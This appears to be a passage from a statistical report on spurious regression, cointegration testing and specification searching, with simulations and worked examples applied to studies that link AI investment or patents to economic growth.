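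Granger and colleagues ran a similar comparison for unrelated series with 100 observations. The effective sample sizes in the table come from Kendall's formula.

| Autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample size | False positives, usual test | False positives, Newey–West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 28 | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 51.5% | 30.6% |
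| 1 (random walk) | formula fails | 77.0% | 62.0% |

More data help the Newey–West test if the series are stationary. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, its false positive rate fell to 12.8% with 10,000 observations, while the usual test's rate stayed at 52%. For random walks, the Newey–West test's false positive rate rose to 92.5%.

Analysts generally compare the t-statistic with a critical value of about 2, which is right if the standard error is known precisely. The older theory justifies this by assuming that S becomes a negligible share of the sample as n grows, so that the estimate of Ω becomes precise. In a sample of 15, the estimate is still imprecise. It may rest on a few noisy covariances, and the t-statistic is large whenever the estimate happens to be small.

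Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) worked out what happens if S stays a fixed proportion, b, of the sample. The estimate of Ω then remains random however long the series is, and the t-statistic has wider tails than a normal distribution. The resulting "fixed-b" critical values are larger than 2 and increase with b.

Lazarus and colleagues recommend combining them with a much higher S, 1.3 times the square root of n. With 200 observations this means 19 lags instead of 5. In the simulation that gave 18.0% false positives, the new rule gave 10.8%. They also recommend a variant that replaces the lags with cosine waves and takes its critical values from the ordinary Student t distribution. That variant gave 9.7%. Its number of degrees of freedom is 0.4 times n to the power 2/3, rounded down, so the critical value is easy to work out for any length:

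| Observations | Degrees of freedom | t-value needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 2 | 4.3 |

The method in the last row can't be expected to restore a true 5% test for a typical pair of economic levels, because Lazarus and colleagues designed their rules for an autocorrelation in z of at most 0.7, which corresponds to about 0.84 in each series. A regression of GDP on AI investment is well outside that range.

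The corrections also reduce power, the chance of detecting a real effect. In a test of a simple average with 200 observations, the textbook Newey–West method lost at most 3 percentage points of power compared with a test using the true variance. An older method that sets S equal to the whole sample lost up to 23 points. A study of 15 quarters that uses corrected critical values and finds nothing significant therefore provides very little evidence about whether AI affects output.

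### How many slow movements fit in a sample

A series with many observations can still hold little information about slow movements. Suppose an economist wants to know whether productivity tends to grow faster in decades when investment is high. Müller and Watson (2019), in *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, point out that the quarterly US record from 1948 to 2019 has 285 observations but only seven decades, and fewer than three separate periods of 25 years. The effective sample size for this question is therefore closer to seven than to 285.

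Their method gives an exact count. They regress a series on a constant and a set of cosine waves. The first wave completes half a cycle over the record, the second a full cycle, and so on, so in a record of T years the j-th wave has a period of 2T/j years. Each wave's coefficient gives one piece of information about slow movements. In the 71-year record, fourteen waves have periods of about ten years or more, so 14 numbers plus the average summarize the slow movements in 285 quarters of data.

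In 15 years of data, the waves have periods of 30, 15, 10, 7.5, 6 and 5 years, and shorter. Only three have periods of at least ten years, and six have periods of at least five. If the slow movements of two growth rates are unrelated and behave like independent draws, a correlation based on three coefficients must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

The count is lower still for a steady rise, such as the spread of a new technology. The coefficient on the first wave alone captures more than 98% of the variance of a straight line. If AI use and output both rise steadily from 2023 to 2026, the two series match on essentially one number, whether the data are yearly, quarterly or daily.

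Even long records leave a lot of uncertainty. Müller and Watson use 71 years of data to estimate the correlation between slow movements in the growth of US GDP per person and of total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Economic theory ties the two closely together, yet the 90% range for the correlation runs from 0.60 to 0.93. Their 95% interval for the average growth of total factor productivity over the same period is 0.72% to 1.69% a year, which helps explain why a change in that average takes so long to detect.

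This approach discards the quarter-to-quarter movements, which make up most of the data. Those movements would be informative if the two series were related in the same way from quarter to quarter as over decades, and standard time-series models use them on that assumption. Müller and Watson accept that this is sensible where short-run and long-run behaviour are tightly linked, but warn that it can be seriously misleading where they are not. The link looks weak for AI, because firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology, so quarterly changes in AI use and output may not reveal much about its eventual effect.

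Their method also involves a tradeoff between bias and noise. Using more waves gives more degrees of freedom, but the extra waves are faster, and in a positively autocorrelated series faster movements are smaller. With 285 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the fourteenth wave has only 68% of the variance that the test is meant to estimate. With 15 observations, the same formula gives roughly 50% for the first wave and 20% for the second, so even two waves are too many in a very short record.

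### Monthly values of a slow series

Replacing 15 annual observations with the 180 monthly values of the same series adds little information. Suppose each series retains 60% of its value from one year to the next, with the decay spread evenly over the months. Kendall's formula then gives an effective sample size of 7.1 for annual data, 7.6 for quarterly data and 7.7 for monthly data.

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that observations are independent, so moving from 15 annual observations to 180 monthly ones over the same period lowers the correlation needed for significance from 0.51 to 0.15. But when each value in a series depends on earlier ones, correlations between unrelated series vary almost as widely in the monthly data as in the annual data. The false positive rate therefore rises from roughly one in six to about two in three.

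Granger and Newbold likewise noted that one more value adds little information to a smooth series of about twenty. The Census Bureau's two-weekly figures on AI use by firms are useful for dating a sudden change, but a year of them still covers only one year of a slow rise.

### Overlapping growth rates

News reports and economic studies often use year-on-year growth, the change from the same quarter a year earlier. Although this is a change and not a level, it can still lead to spurious correlation if an analyst calculates it every quarter, because successive values overlap. Growth to the third quarter of 2026 is the sum of four quarterly changes, and growth to the second quarter includes three of the same four.

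If the quarterly changes are independent, year-on-year growth has an autocorrelation of 0.75 after one quarter, 0.5 after two and 0.25 after three. For two unrelated series of this kind, the variance of the correlation is larger than with independent observations by a factor of

1 + 2(0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25²) = 2.75

Fifteen quarters of year-on-year growth hold about as much information as five or six independent observations, even though the underlying quarterly changes were independent. In a long record, the usual 5% test would give a false positive about 24% of the time.

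Monthly data are worse, because successive year-on-year figures share eleven of their twelve months. Granger and colleagues simulated nearly the same case, in which each value was the sum of the latest eleven random shocks. With 100 observations, the usual test gave a significant relation between unrelated series in 45% of runs, and Newey–West standard errors reduced this only to 22.5%. Neither series had a trend or a unit root, so the overlap alone produced these false results.

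### Interpolating annual data

Interpolation adds no measurements to a series, whereas monthly figures and overlapping growth rates add some. An analyst who interpolates has one value a year, draws a line or curve through them, and reads off quarterly figures. If two series have four annual values each, each still has only four measurements after interpolation.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
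|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 10 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Series B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The two series have a correlation of 0.75, and with four annual observations the p-value is 0.25. Straight-line interpolation adds three quarterly values between each pair of annual values, such as 11, 12 and 13 between the first two values of series A. Each series then has 13 quarterly values. The correlation is almost unchanged at 0.77, but the p-value falls to 0.002.

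Interpolation also inflates significance when an analyst uses changes instead of levels. The three annual changes are 4, −2 and 6 for series A and 1, 2 and 1 for series B. Their correlation is −0.97, with a p-value of 0.15. Interpolation turns them into twelve quarterly changes by dividing each annual change by four and repeating the result four times. The correlation is still −0.97, but the p-value falls below one in a million. From four years of data, an analyst could report a highly significant positive relation in levels and an even more significant negative one in changes.

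*Patents and Economic Growth in Morocco* (Bouzggd, Elbourki and Arbia, 2025) uses interpolation to study a question very similar to the one about AI. It converts 20 annual observations, from 2004 to 2023, into quarterly data to "capture finer temporal variability". Twenty years contain 80 quarters, but the paper's tables report 84 observations, with no explanation for the other four. The paper then fits an autoregressive distributed lag (ARDL) model, which explains a series by its own past values and the present and past values of other series. It finds that a 1% increase in patent applications is associated with 0.26% more GDP in the long run, with a p-value of 0.027.

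The model has 16 coefficients, counting all the lags and the constant. With the original annual data, the lags would use up two years and leave only 18 observations to estimate them all. The interpolation makes a model of this size look feasible. As a rough guide, quadrupling the observations without adding information halves the standard errors. Doubling the standard errors to correct for this would reduce the t-statistic on patents from about 2.3 to about 1.1, well short of significance.

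Bouzggd and colleagues checked their model. Its errors passed tests for autocorrelation, normality and constant variance, and a test for a lasting relation between the levels gave a statistic of 12.7, far above the 1% threshold of about 4.5. These results are not reassuring, because the tests assume that the quarterly figures are real measurements. A model that includes past values of a smoothly interpolated series can predict the next value very well, and its errors may then show no sign of a problem.

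The same practice appears in research on AI. *Do Artificial Intelligence Investments, Financial Development, and Energy Security Risks Promote Renewable Energy Transition?* (2025) examines whether AI, measured by the number of US AI patents, has increased renewable energy use. The study turns 31 years of annual data, from 1990 to 2020, into 124 quarterly values using quadratic match-sum, which fits a curve through neighbouring years so that each year's four quarters add up to the annual figure. The curve is smoother than a straight line but contains no more information.

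AI patents and renewable energy use have a correlation of 0.96 in these data, which the study presents as evidence that AI investment strongly drives the adoption of renewables. Both series rose over the period, so a correlation this high would be unsurprising even without interpolation. An ARDL model gives a long-run effect of 0.35, significant at the 1% level.

The short-run results are harder to defend. The US renewable energy study reports that AI patents have a significant effect on renewable energy use within the same quarter, and that about 32% of any departure from the long-run relation disappears in one period. Annual totals cannot show whether renewable energy use rose in the same quarter as patents or three quarters later. The timing within each year comes from the curve used to estimate quarterly values from those totals.

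## What differencing and cointegration tests can and cannot repair

Economists who suspect that a regression between two series in levels is spurious can difference the series, which removes most of the trending and wandering. They can also test whether the levels are cointegrated, meaning that some weighted combination of them is stationary. Both methods work well on long records. With 15 to 25 annual observations, differencing still prevents most false positives but can easily hide a real effect, while cointegration tests often miss real relations and sometimes find false ones.

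### Regressions on changes

If yₜ = a + b·xₜ + eₜ holds in every period, subtracting the previous period's equation gives

Δyₜ = b·Δxₜ + Δeₜ

Differencing the equation y = a + bx + e leaves the slope b unchanged. If x and y are unrelated random walks, b is zero and the error e is a random walk, so the usual significance test fails on levels. The changes in e are independent, so the same test works on changes.

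In Sheppard's British consumption data for 1947 to 1962, which Granger and Newbold cite, differencing lowered the adjusted R-squared from 0.99 to −0.03. The Durbin–Watson statistic rose from 0.59, a clear sign of autocorrelated errors, to 2.21, close to the value of 2 expected without autocorrelation. By the unadjusted R-squared, changes in autonomous expenditure and the money stock accounted for about 12% of the variation in the changes in consumption, slightly less than the 14% or so that two columns of random numbers would account for on average.

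Money may still have affected consumption. If the true correlation between two sets of changes is 0.3, a sample of 15 will give a significant result only about one time in five. The 0.99 correlation was very weak evidence of an effect, and 15 changes were too few to settle the question.

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing any series that looked highly autocorrelated, but denied that this was a "universal sure-fire solution". They suggested building models for both levels and changes and interpreting the two together. A theory that holds for levels implies an equivalent relation for changes, so a researcher loses nothing by reporting both. A study of AI and growth that reports only levels omits an easy and informative check.

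### What differencing misses

Differencing does not remove every false positive. Ventosa-Santaulària, Vera-Valdés and Martínez-Olmos (2016), in *A comment on 'Resolving spurious regressions and serially correlated errors'*, simulated unrelated series whose growth rates were themselves persistent, with autocorrelations of 0.7 and 0.8. With 100 observations, the relation between the differenced series was significant in the usual 5% test in 26% of runs. In another simulation, where both series changed trend halfway through, it was significant in 30% of runs.

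Differencing turns a steeper trend into a higher average change, so two series that speed up at the same date remain correlated after differencing. If two unrelated growth rates both step up by two standard deviations halfway through, their expected correlation is 0.5, and about half of such pairs would pass the usual significance test with 15 observations. AI spending and output could both have started growing faster in 2023 for different reasons, and differencing would not reveal this.

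Short-lived noise causes a milder problem. When Granger and Newbold added independent noise to their random walks, tests on changes gave false positives in 7% to 13% of runs. Noise that raises one quarter's figure raises that quarter's change and lowers the next quarter's change, so the changes are no longer independent.

Differencing can also remove the evidence for a real effect. Suppose the share of workers using AI rises by exactly two percentage points every year. The yearly changes are identical, so a regression on changes has no variation in adoption from which to estimate a slope. Real adoption is less regular, but the smoother it is, the less precisely a regression on changes can estimate its effect.

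Delayed effects are a further difficulty. Banerjee, Dolado and colleagues (1986), in *Exploring Equilibrium Relationships in Econometrics through Static Models*, used a simple model in which y eventually follows x one for one:

Δyₜ = α₁·Δxₜ − α₂·(y − x)ₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here α₁ is the immediate response and α₂ is the share of any remaining gap that closes each period. With α₁ at 0.1 and α₂ at 0.5, a rise of 1 in x raises y by 0.1 at once, by a total of 0.55 after one period and 0.78 after two. A regression of Δy on Δx gives a slope of about 0.1, a tenth of the long-run effect. Adding lagged changes of x would recover more of that effect, but each lag uses up an observation and adds a coefficient to estimate. The same problem would arise if firms take years to reorganise around AI.

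### Cointegration

Cointegration is an attempt to keep the information in levels without accepting every pair of wandering series as related. Two unit-root series x and y are cointegrated if, for some a and b, the gap

zₜ = yₜ − a − b·xₜ

is stationary. The price of wheat in one town may wander without limit, as may the price in the next town, but traders will move grain if the two prices drift too far apart. The gap between them therefore tends to close. With unrelated random walks, no choice of b has this effect, because the gap is another wandering series.

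Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, gave the idea its standard form and proposed a test. They also proved that cointegrated series always have an error-correction model, in which at least one of the series responds to the previous period's gap:

Δyₜ = c + g·Δxₜ − λ·zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The coefficient g is the immediate effect of x, b is the long-run effect, and λ is the share of the gap that closes each period. A regression on changes alone omits the λ term, so it is the wrong model for cointegrated series.

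### The Engle–Granger procedure

Engle and Granger's main example uses quarterly US data on consumption and disposable income per person from 1947 to mid-1981. The analyst first checks that each series has a unit root, using a test by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller:

Δxₜ = c + γ·xₜ₋₁ + δ₁·Δxₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ

γ is zero for a random walk and negative for a stationary series, in which unusually high values tend to be followed by falls. The lagged changes absorb any autocorrelation that would distort the test. The t-statistic on γ was +0.77 for consumption and −0.01 for income, so neither series looked stationary in levels. Repeating the test on the changes gave −5.36 and −6.27, so both series looked stationary after differencing.

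The next step, regressing the level of consumption on the level of income, gave a slope of 0.23, an R-squared of 0.99 and a t-statistic of 123. The t-statistic is meaningless here because this is the kind of regression Granger and Newbold warned about. The Durbin–Watson statistic was 0.47, even lower than the 0.59 in the British example. We cannot tell from a close fit or visible autocorrelation whether a regression is spurious or cointegrated.

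To test for cointegration, the analyst applies the Dickey–Fuller test to the errors of that regression. The thresholds are stricter than for an ordinary series because least squares has already picked the slope that makes the errors as small as possible, which makes them look stationary. With four lagged changes, the statistic was −3.1, almost exactly at the 5% threshold. The lags were not significant, and dropping them gave −4.3, beyond the 1% threshold. The choice of lags moved the result from borderline to strong even with 138 quarters of data.

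Finally, the analyst puts the estimated gap into an error-correction model. Each quarter, changes in consumption closed about 14% of the gap between consumption and the level implied by its long-run relation to income. The corresponding term in the equation for income was not significant, which suggests that consumption adjusted to income rather than the reverse.

The test does not accept every pair of rising series as cointegrated. US wages and consumer prices both rose through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, but the statistics were only −0.6 and +0.2, depending on which series was the outcome. Engle and Granger suggested that wages and prices might be cointegrated once productivity was added.

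Even a sound finding of cointegration does not establish that x causes y. At least one series has to adjust when the two depart from their long-run relationship, but it may be the one the researcher treats as the cause. AI investment might follow GDP because firms invest more in good years. A third wandering series, such as the supply of cheap computing power, could also drive both.

### Critical values for short series

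MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, used very large simulations to calculate how the thresholds depend on the length of the record. For two series and a constant, the 5% critical value is

C = −3.33613 − 6.1101/T − 6.823/T²

where T is the number of observations in the test on the errors, one fewer than the number of levels. The second column below applies this formula, and the others use his equivalent coefficients for a regression with a time trend and for one outcome with four explanatory series.

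| T | Two series | Two series and a time trend | Five series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −3.77 | −4.47 | −5.41 |
| 20 | −3.66 | −4.29 | −5.15 |
| 100 | −3.40 | −3.88 | −4.56 |

The row for 15 observations is an extrapolation, because his smallest simulated sample had 20. The critical value for an ordinary one-sided t-test with 15 observations is only about −1.8.

The choice of column matters for economic data because, as MacKinnon warns, the critical values without a time trend can mislead when the series drift. For example, if two unrelated series each follow a straight-line trend plus stationary noise, some weighted combination of them cancels the trends and leaves only the noise, so the test can find cointegration where there is no relation.

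A rough formula shows how often this will happen. If each period's gap retains a fraction ρ of the previous one, the typical Dickey–Fuller statistic is

t ≈ −√[T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]

For two steady trends with independent noise, ρ is zero. With T = 25, the typical statistic is −5.0, well past the threshold of −3.6, so the test would usually indicate cointegration. Strictly, the test does not apply, because neither series has a unit root. But a preliminary test that allows only for a constant tends to misclassify a trend as a unit root, so the analyst needs to allow for a trend at every stage.

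For the six quarters of AI use and GDP from the start of this report, the Engle–Granger statistic is −4.8. MacKinnon's formula, applied to far fewer observations than it was designed for, also gives a threshold of −4.8. An analyst could present this as borderline evidence of a long-run relation between AI use and GDP. With a time trend in the regression, the statistic is −3.0, well short of the new threshold of −6.2, and the slope falls from $65 billion to $22 billion per percentage point.

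### The Johansen and ARDL bounds tests

The Engle–Granger test requires the analyst to choose one series as the outcome, and it looks for a single relation. Søren Johansen's test treats all the series alike and can find several relations. It stacks the m series into a vector X and estimates

ΔXₜ = c + Π·Xₜ₋₁ + Γ·ΔXₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If there is no cointegration, past levels do not help to predict changes and the matrix Π is zero. Otherwise its rank, the number of independent rows, is the number of cointegrating relations. The test finds the combinations of past levels that best predict combinations of changes, and calls their squared correlations λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Its trace statistic for no cointegration is

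trace = −T·Σ ln(1 − λᵢ)

A large value is evidence of cointegration. The usual thresholds assume that no series needs differencing more than once, that the model has enough lags to leave independent errors, and that the record is long.

Hashem Pesaran, Yongcheol Shin and Richard Smith introduced the ARDL bounds test in 2001 for analysts who do not know which of their series have unit roots. With one explanatory series, it estimates

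Δyₜ = c + π·yₜ₋₁ + θ·xₜ₋₁ + g·Δxₜ + eₜ

and uses an F-statistic to test whether π and θ are both zero. The lower threshold applies if every explanatory series is stationary and the upper one if they all have unit roots. Above the upper threshold, the test indicates a long-run relation, and between the two it is inconclusive.

The test still assumes that no series needs differencing twice and that the errors are not autocorrelated. It also assumes that the explanatory series do not respond to the level of the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for AI investment and GDP, since firms can afford more data centres when the economy is large.

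Documentation from the software company Estima says that ARDL models generally avoid the spurious regression problem, because the lags let the model difference the data where necessary. This is a fair point about the short-run coefficients. In the equation above, g measures the effect of a change in x, which is stationary, so the usual t-test on g works in a long record. But a long-run claim depends on the coefficients on the levels, which have to be tested against the special thresholds of the bounds test.

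### Why these tests are weak on 15 to 25 observations

The formula for the typical Dickey–Fuller statistic also shows how much data the Engle–Granger test needs. In the table, "persistence" is the fraction of the gap that remains after one year. The last column gives the T at which the typical statistic just reaches MacKinnon's 5% threshold for two series. At that T, the test detects a real relation roughly half the time.

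| Persistence of the gap | Time for half the gap to close | Typical statistic, T = 20 | Typical statistic, T = 100 | T needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | −2.6 | −5.8 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 years | −1.5 | −3.3 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | −1.0 | −2.3 | 215 |

With 20 annual observations, the threshold is −3.66, so the test would usually miss even a relation in which half of any gap closes within a year. Monthly data for the same years would not help much.

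Engle and Granger's simulations with 100 observations agree reasonably well with this calculation. At a persistence of 0.8, the simple version of their test detected cointegration in 59% of runs, and the version with four lagged changes, which they recommend for most economic data, detected it in 31%. At a persistence of 0.9, the rates were 15% and 11%. The recommended version did better in simulations where the errors had a strong four-period pattern, with detection rates of 61% and 90%, so its power depends on more than the speed of adjustment.

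The preliminary unit-root tests are weak for the same reason. MacKinnon's 5% threshold for a single series is −3.02 when T is 20. A stationary series that retains 80% of its value each year has a typical statistic of −1.5, so the test will usually fail to distinguish it from a random walk. A table showing that every series has a unit root is therefore weak support for the cointegration test that follows.

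A t-test on λ, the adjustment coefficient in the error-correction model, can have more power than a Durbin–Watson test on the errors of the levels regression. Banerjee and colleagues ran both tests on simulated data. With 66 observations and a tenth of the gap closing each period, the Durbin–Watson test detected cointegration in 11% of runs at one noise setting and 17% at another. The t-test detected it in 93% and 46%, respectively, but had an advantage because it used the true long-run coefficient. When half the gap closed each period, both tests detected cointegration in every run.

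When the long-run coefficient also had to be estimated, t-tests using ordinary critical values gave false positives in 16% to 21% of runs with 66 observations. *Distributions of error correction tests for cointegration* (Ericsson and MacKinnon, 2002) provides critical values that account for the number of series and the sample size, and a careful study should use them.

Estimates of the long-run effect are also unreliable in short records, even when the relation is real. In theory, the error in the Engle–Granger slope shrinks in proportion to 1/T, much faster than in an ordinary regression, because x wanders further as the sample grows and the gap does not. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, with a true slope of −2 and a gap persistence of 0.9, estimates from 33 observations were off by 0.59 on average. Doubling the sample reduced this only to 0.47.

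Johansen's test has the opposite weakness and finds cointegration too often in short samples. It searches for the combinations of series with the strongest correlations, and in a small sample some combination will fit well by chance. A common correction by Gregory Reinsel and Sung Ahn multiplies the trace statistic by (T − mk)/T, where T is the number of usable observations, m is the number of series and k is the number of lags in levels. With five series, two lags and 25 annual observations, of which 23 are usable, the factor is 13/23, so the uncorrected statistic is about 1.8 times too large. When the series are not cointegrated, the statistic averages about 54 in a long record, below the 5% threshold of about 70. In this short record it would average about 95, and the uncorrected test would report cointegration in most samples that had none.

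The thresholds for the bounds test have a similar problem, because Pesaran and his coauthors calculated them for very long records. Paresh Narayan published small-sample tables in 2005, but these start at 30 observations. With four explanatory series and a constant, the upper 5% threshold is about 4.0 in the original tables and 4.8 in Narayan's for 30 observations. An F-statistic of 4.4 is therefore significant by the original tables but inconclusive by Narayan's, and neither set covers a study with 20 observations.

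Extending the tables would not fully solve this. Stewart (2010), in *Finite Sample Sensitivity of the Critical Value of an F-test for Cointegration*, found that the correct threshold for a closely related F-test in a finite sample depends on the autocorrelation and lag length of the process behind the data. The analyst has to estimate both from the same few observations.

Counting coefficients makes the difficulty concrete. An ARDL model with four explanatory series and one lag of everything is

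yₜ = c + φ·yₜ₋₁ + Σ(bⱼ·xⱼ,ₜ + dⱼ·xⱼ,ₜ₋₁) + eₜ, for j from 1 to 4

A regression of y on its own first lag and on the current and lagged values of four x variables has ten coefficients, including the constant. With 25 annual observations, 24 are usable after the lag, which leaves 14 degrees of freedom. With 15 observations, only four degrees of freedom remain. Adding a second lag of every variable raises the count to 15 coefficients and, with 25 years of data, leaves eight degrees of freedom.

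The headline result of such a model is usually a long-run effect, which for each explanatory series is

(bⱼ + dⱼ)/(1 − φ)

This ratio is very sensitive to φ when φ is close to one. If bⱼ + dⱼ is 0.02, the long-run effect is 0.1 when φ is 0.8, 0.2 when φ is 0.9 and 0.4 when φ is 0.95. Two dozen observations are rarely enough to distinguish these values of φ, so the size of the effect is much less certain than a small p-value for it might suggest.

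### McCallum and his critics

If McCallum is right that correcting for autocorrelated errors removes most spurious results, much of this differencing and testing is unnecessary for avoiding them. He tested the correction on the random walks described earlier and on stationary series in which 80% of each value carries over to the next period. With 50 observations, the correction reduced false positives in the stationary series from 34% to 6.5%.

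His remedy is closer to differencing than it may appear. The analyst estimates the fraction ρ of each error that carries over to the next, then fits

yₜ − ρ·yₜ₋₁ = a(1 − ρ) + b·(xₜ − ρ·xₜ₋₁) + uₜ

This correction is the same as the regression on changes if ρ is one, and removes only part of the previous level if ρ is smaller. *The "spurious regression problem" in the classical regression model framework* (Kolev, 2011) supports McCallum with simulations in which such corrections solve the problem, while full differencing wastes information when ρ is below one. Agiakloglou and Agiropoulos also report that the correction removes spurious results for stationary series in which each value depends on the one before.

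Critics mainly reply that economic series are seldom so simple. Sollis (2011), in *Spurious regression*, shows that the correction works less well when series depend on values from more than one period back. Martínez-Rivera and Ventosa-Santaulària (2012), in *A comment on 'Is the spurious regression problem spurious?'*, argue that autocorrelation is only one source of the problem. Trends and structural breaks also cause it, and correcting for short-lived autocorrelation does not reliably deal with them.

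Ventosa-Santaulària and colleagues then tested a related remedy, adding the previous value of y to the regression. It worked well with stationary series. With 100 observations of unrelated random walks, the usual test still gave false positives in about 17% of runs, and reducing this to 5% required a critical t-value of 2.69 instead of about 2. When the series had drift and a break in trend, the remedy gave false positives in every run. Differencing the same series lowered the rate to 30%, still well above 5%.

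Wu and colleagues add the time trend described earlier and any breaks in trend to the regression, then correct for autocorrelation. In their simulations of unrelated trending series with 50 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.9, this reduced the false positive rate to about 7%, or 7% to 8% when one series had a break. The simulations assume that the analyst knows when the breaks occurred. The econometrician David Giles warns that adding a time trend alone does not prevent spurious regression between random walks.

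The critics are right that McCallum's correction depends on having a reasonable model of the errors. With only 15 or 20 observations, the estimate of ρ is also imprecise and badly biased. By a standard approximation, a series of 15 values with a true autocorrelation of 0.9 gives an estimate of about 0.65 on average, and a correction based on that estimate leaves much of the autocorrelation in place.

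Differencing avoids this bias because it sets ρ to one instead of estimating it. It is therefore the safer check against a false positive when two trending series are short, unless growth shifted in both at about the same time. But neither differencing nor McCallum's correction recovers a slow long-run effect. Engle and Granger point out that both give the wrong long-run slope when the series are cointegrated. An analyst who wants to estimate the eventual effect of AI on output from 15 annual observations has to use the levels, where the tests are least able to tell a real relation from a spurious one.

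## How searching many series and specifications produces false findings

An economist who wants to know whether AI raises growth can measure AI by patents, private investment in AI companies or spending on computing, and can compare each measure with GDP, wages or productivity. Each comparison is another chance of a false positive. If the economist publishes only the significant result, readers cannot tell how many tests came before it.

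### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose an analyst runs m independent tests and none of the relations is real. Each test has a probability α of a false positive, so the probability that all m correctly show nothing is (1 − α)ᵐ. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

At a 5% significance level, 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of producing at least one false positive. For unrelated random walks of 50 values, the usual test has a false positive rate of about 76%, so two independent tests have a 94% chance.

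| Number of tests | Valid 5% test | Random walks, 15 observations | Random walks, 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 38% | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 62% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 14 | 51% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the result of one test does not help to predict the result of another. Different specifications of one regression use mostly the same data, so their results are far from independent. Adding a control variable or starting the sample a year later may change the t-statistic only a little. If 14 test statistics have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 14%, compared with 51% if they were independent. The average number of false positives is 0.7 in both cases, but overlapping specifications usually produce none and occasionally produce false positives in most of the 14 tests.

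This clustering also limits what robustness checks can show. If AI patents and GDP correlate only because both trend upwards, they will probably still correlate in a regression with one more lag or without 2020. Ten significant versions of that regression are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### Rainfall, margarine and GDP

In 1980 the econometrician David Hendry showed that cumulative rainfall in the UK explained British inflation better than the money stock did. In *Cointegration Analysis*, Hendry (2008) writes that he wanted to show he understood nonsense regressions well enough to create them at will. He considers econometrics potentially scientific because its "alchemy is creatable, detectable and refutable".

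Hendry did not need to search for his series. Rainfall in any one quarter has little trend, but its running total can only rise and is roughly a random walk with drift. He also included the square of the total, so the fitted line could bend upwards as prices accelerated. Researchers who measure AI by the stock of patents, adding each year's new patents to all the earlier ones, build their series the same way. Unless they write off old patents, the stock will rise even in years when inventors file fewer new ones.

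Tyler Vigen finds spurious correlations by searching many variables. On his website, *spurious correlations*, he matches the divorce rate in Maine with American margarine consumption from 2000 to 2009, and the distance between Uranus and Earth with electricity generation in Paraguay. He has 25,237 variables and reports 636,906,169 correlation calculations. That total is 25,237 squared, which counts every pair twice and includes each variable compared with itself. There are 318,440,466 distinct pairs.

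With so many pairs, some near-perfect correlations are inevitable. If every variable consisted of ten independent random values, about 14 of the pairs would have a correlation beyond ±0.99. Real series have trends, so the actual number is presumably far larger. Vigen lists comparing so many pairs as one reason the site works, along with outliers, small samples and confounders. He also admits that he wrongly treats each year as an independent observation when calculating p-values.

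These searches also produced a correlation of 0.978 between Australian GDP and the number of films Jennifer Lawrence appeared in each year, according to Scientific American's *Book Review* of Vigen's 2015 book. Nobody would believe that the two are causally linked. An economist who compares 20 measures of AI with 10 economic outcomes has only 200 pairs to test, but almost any of them would have a believable explanation. At a false positive rate of 38%, about 76 would be significant even if AI had no effect on any of the outcomes.

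### Choices made after seeing the data

Data dredging means searching many variables, periods or specifications and reporting those that give a significant result. The term suggests somebody who keeps running tests until one works. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that most researchers do not behave like this, and that their p-values can be wrong even if they run only one test. They distinguish four procedures, where y is the data, T is the test statistic and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis:

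- T(y): only one test is possible.
- T(y; φ): the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have made different choices with different data.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

Gelman and Loken think that researchers mostly run one test whose details depend on the data. When critics raise the problem of multiple comparisons, these researchers truthfully reply that they did not run many tests and pick the best result. But a p-value is valid only if they would also have run the same test had the data been different, and few can show that.

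For example, an economist plots GDP growth beside two AI measures that are unrelated to it and to each other. One of them follows GDP growth more closely, so she decides it is the better proxy and runs a single regression with it. Her false positive rate is nearly 10%, the same as if she had run both regressions and reported the better one, because she used the plot to pick the larger of two correlations.

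Her choice may even be sensible. Gelman and Loken cite a point by Macartan Humphreys and colleagues that when several measures are reasonable, the one with a significant result may well be the least noisy. It is still a mistake to rely on that result alone.

The American Statistical Association said in its 2016 statement on p-values that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers ran, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agrees but argues that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

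A study of AI and growth involves at least six such choices. The options below are illustrative, and an economist could defend any of them.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for AI | Patents, research papers, private investment, industrial robots | 4 |
| Outcome | GDP, GDP per person, total factor productivity | 3 |
| Start year | 2000, 2005, 2010 | 3 |
| Lag of the AI variable | None, one year, two years | 3 |
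| Controls | With or without trade, with or without education | 4 |
| Countries | All, high-income, emerging | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 1,296 specifications. If AI had no effect and every test were valid, about 65 of them would be significant on average. Allowing either levels or changes doubles the number to 2,592.

The choice of proxy is probably the hardest to settle by argument. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a 2026 review of company data, points out that some datasets measure invention while others measure use, and that some record what firms do while others record what investors believe about them. These differences, it warns, can lead to different conclusions. An economist can therefore see whether patents or adoption produces a correlation, then give a good reason for preferring that measure.

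Gelman and Loken add that these choices would matter much less if effects and samples were large and measurements were precise. Research on AI and national growth currently has none of these advantages.

### How reliable published economics is

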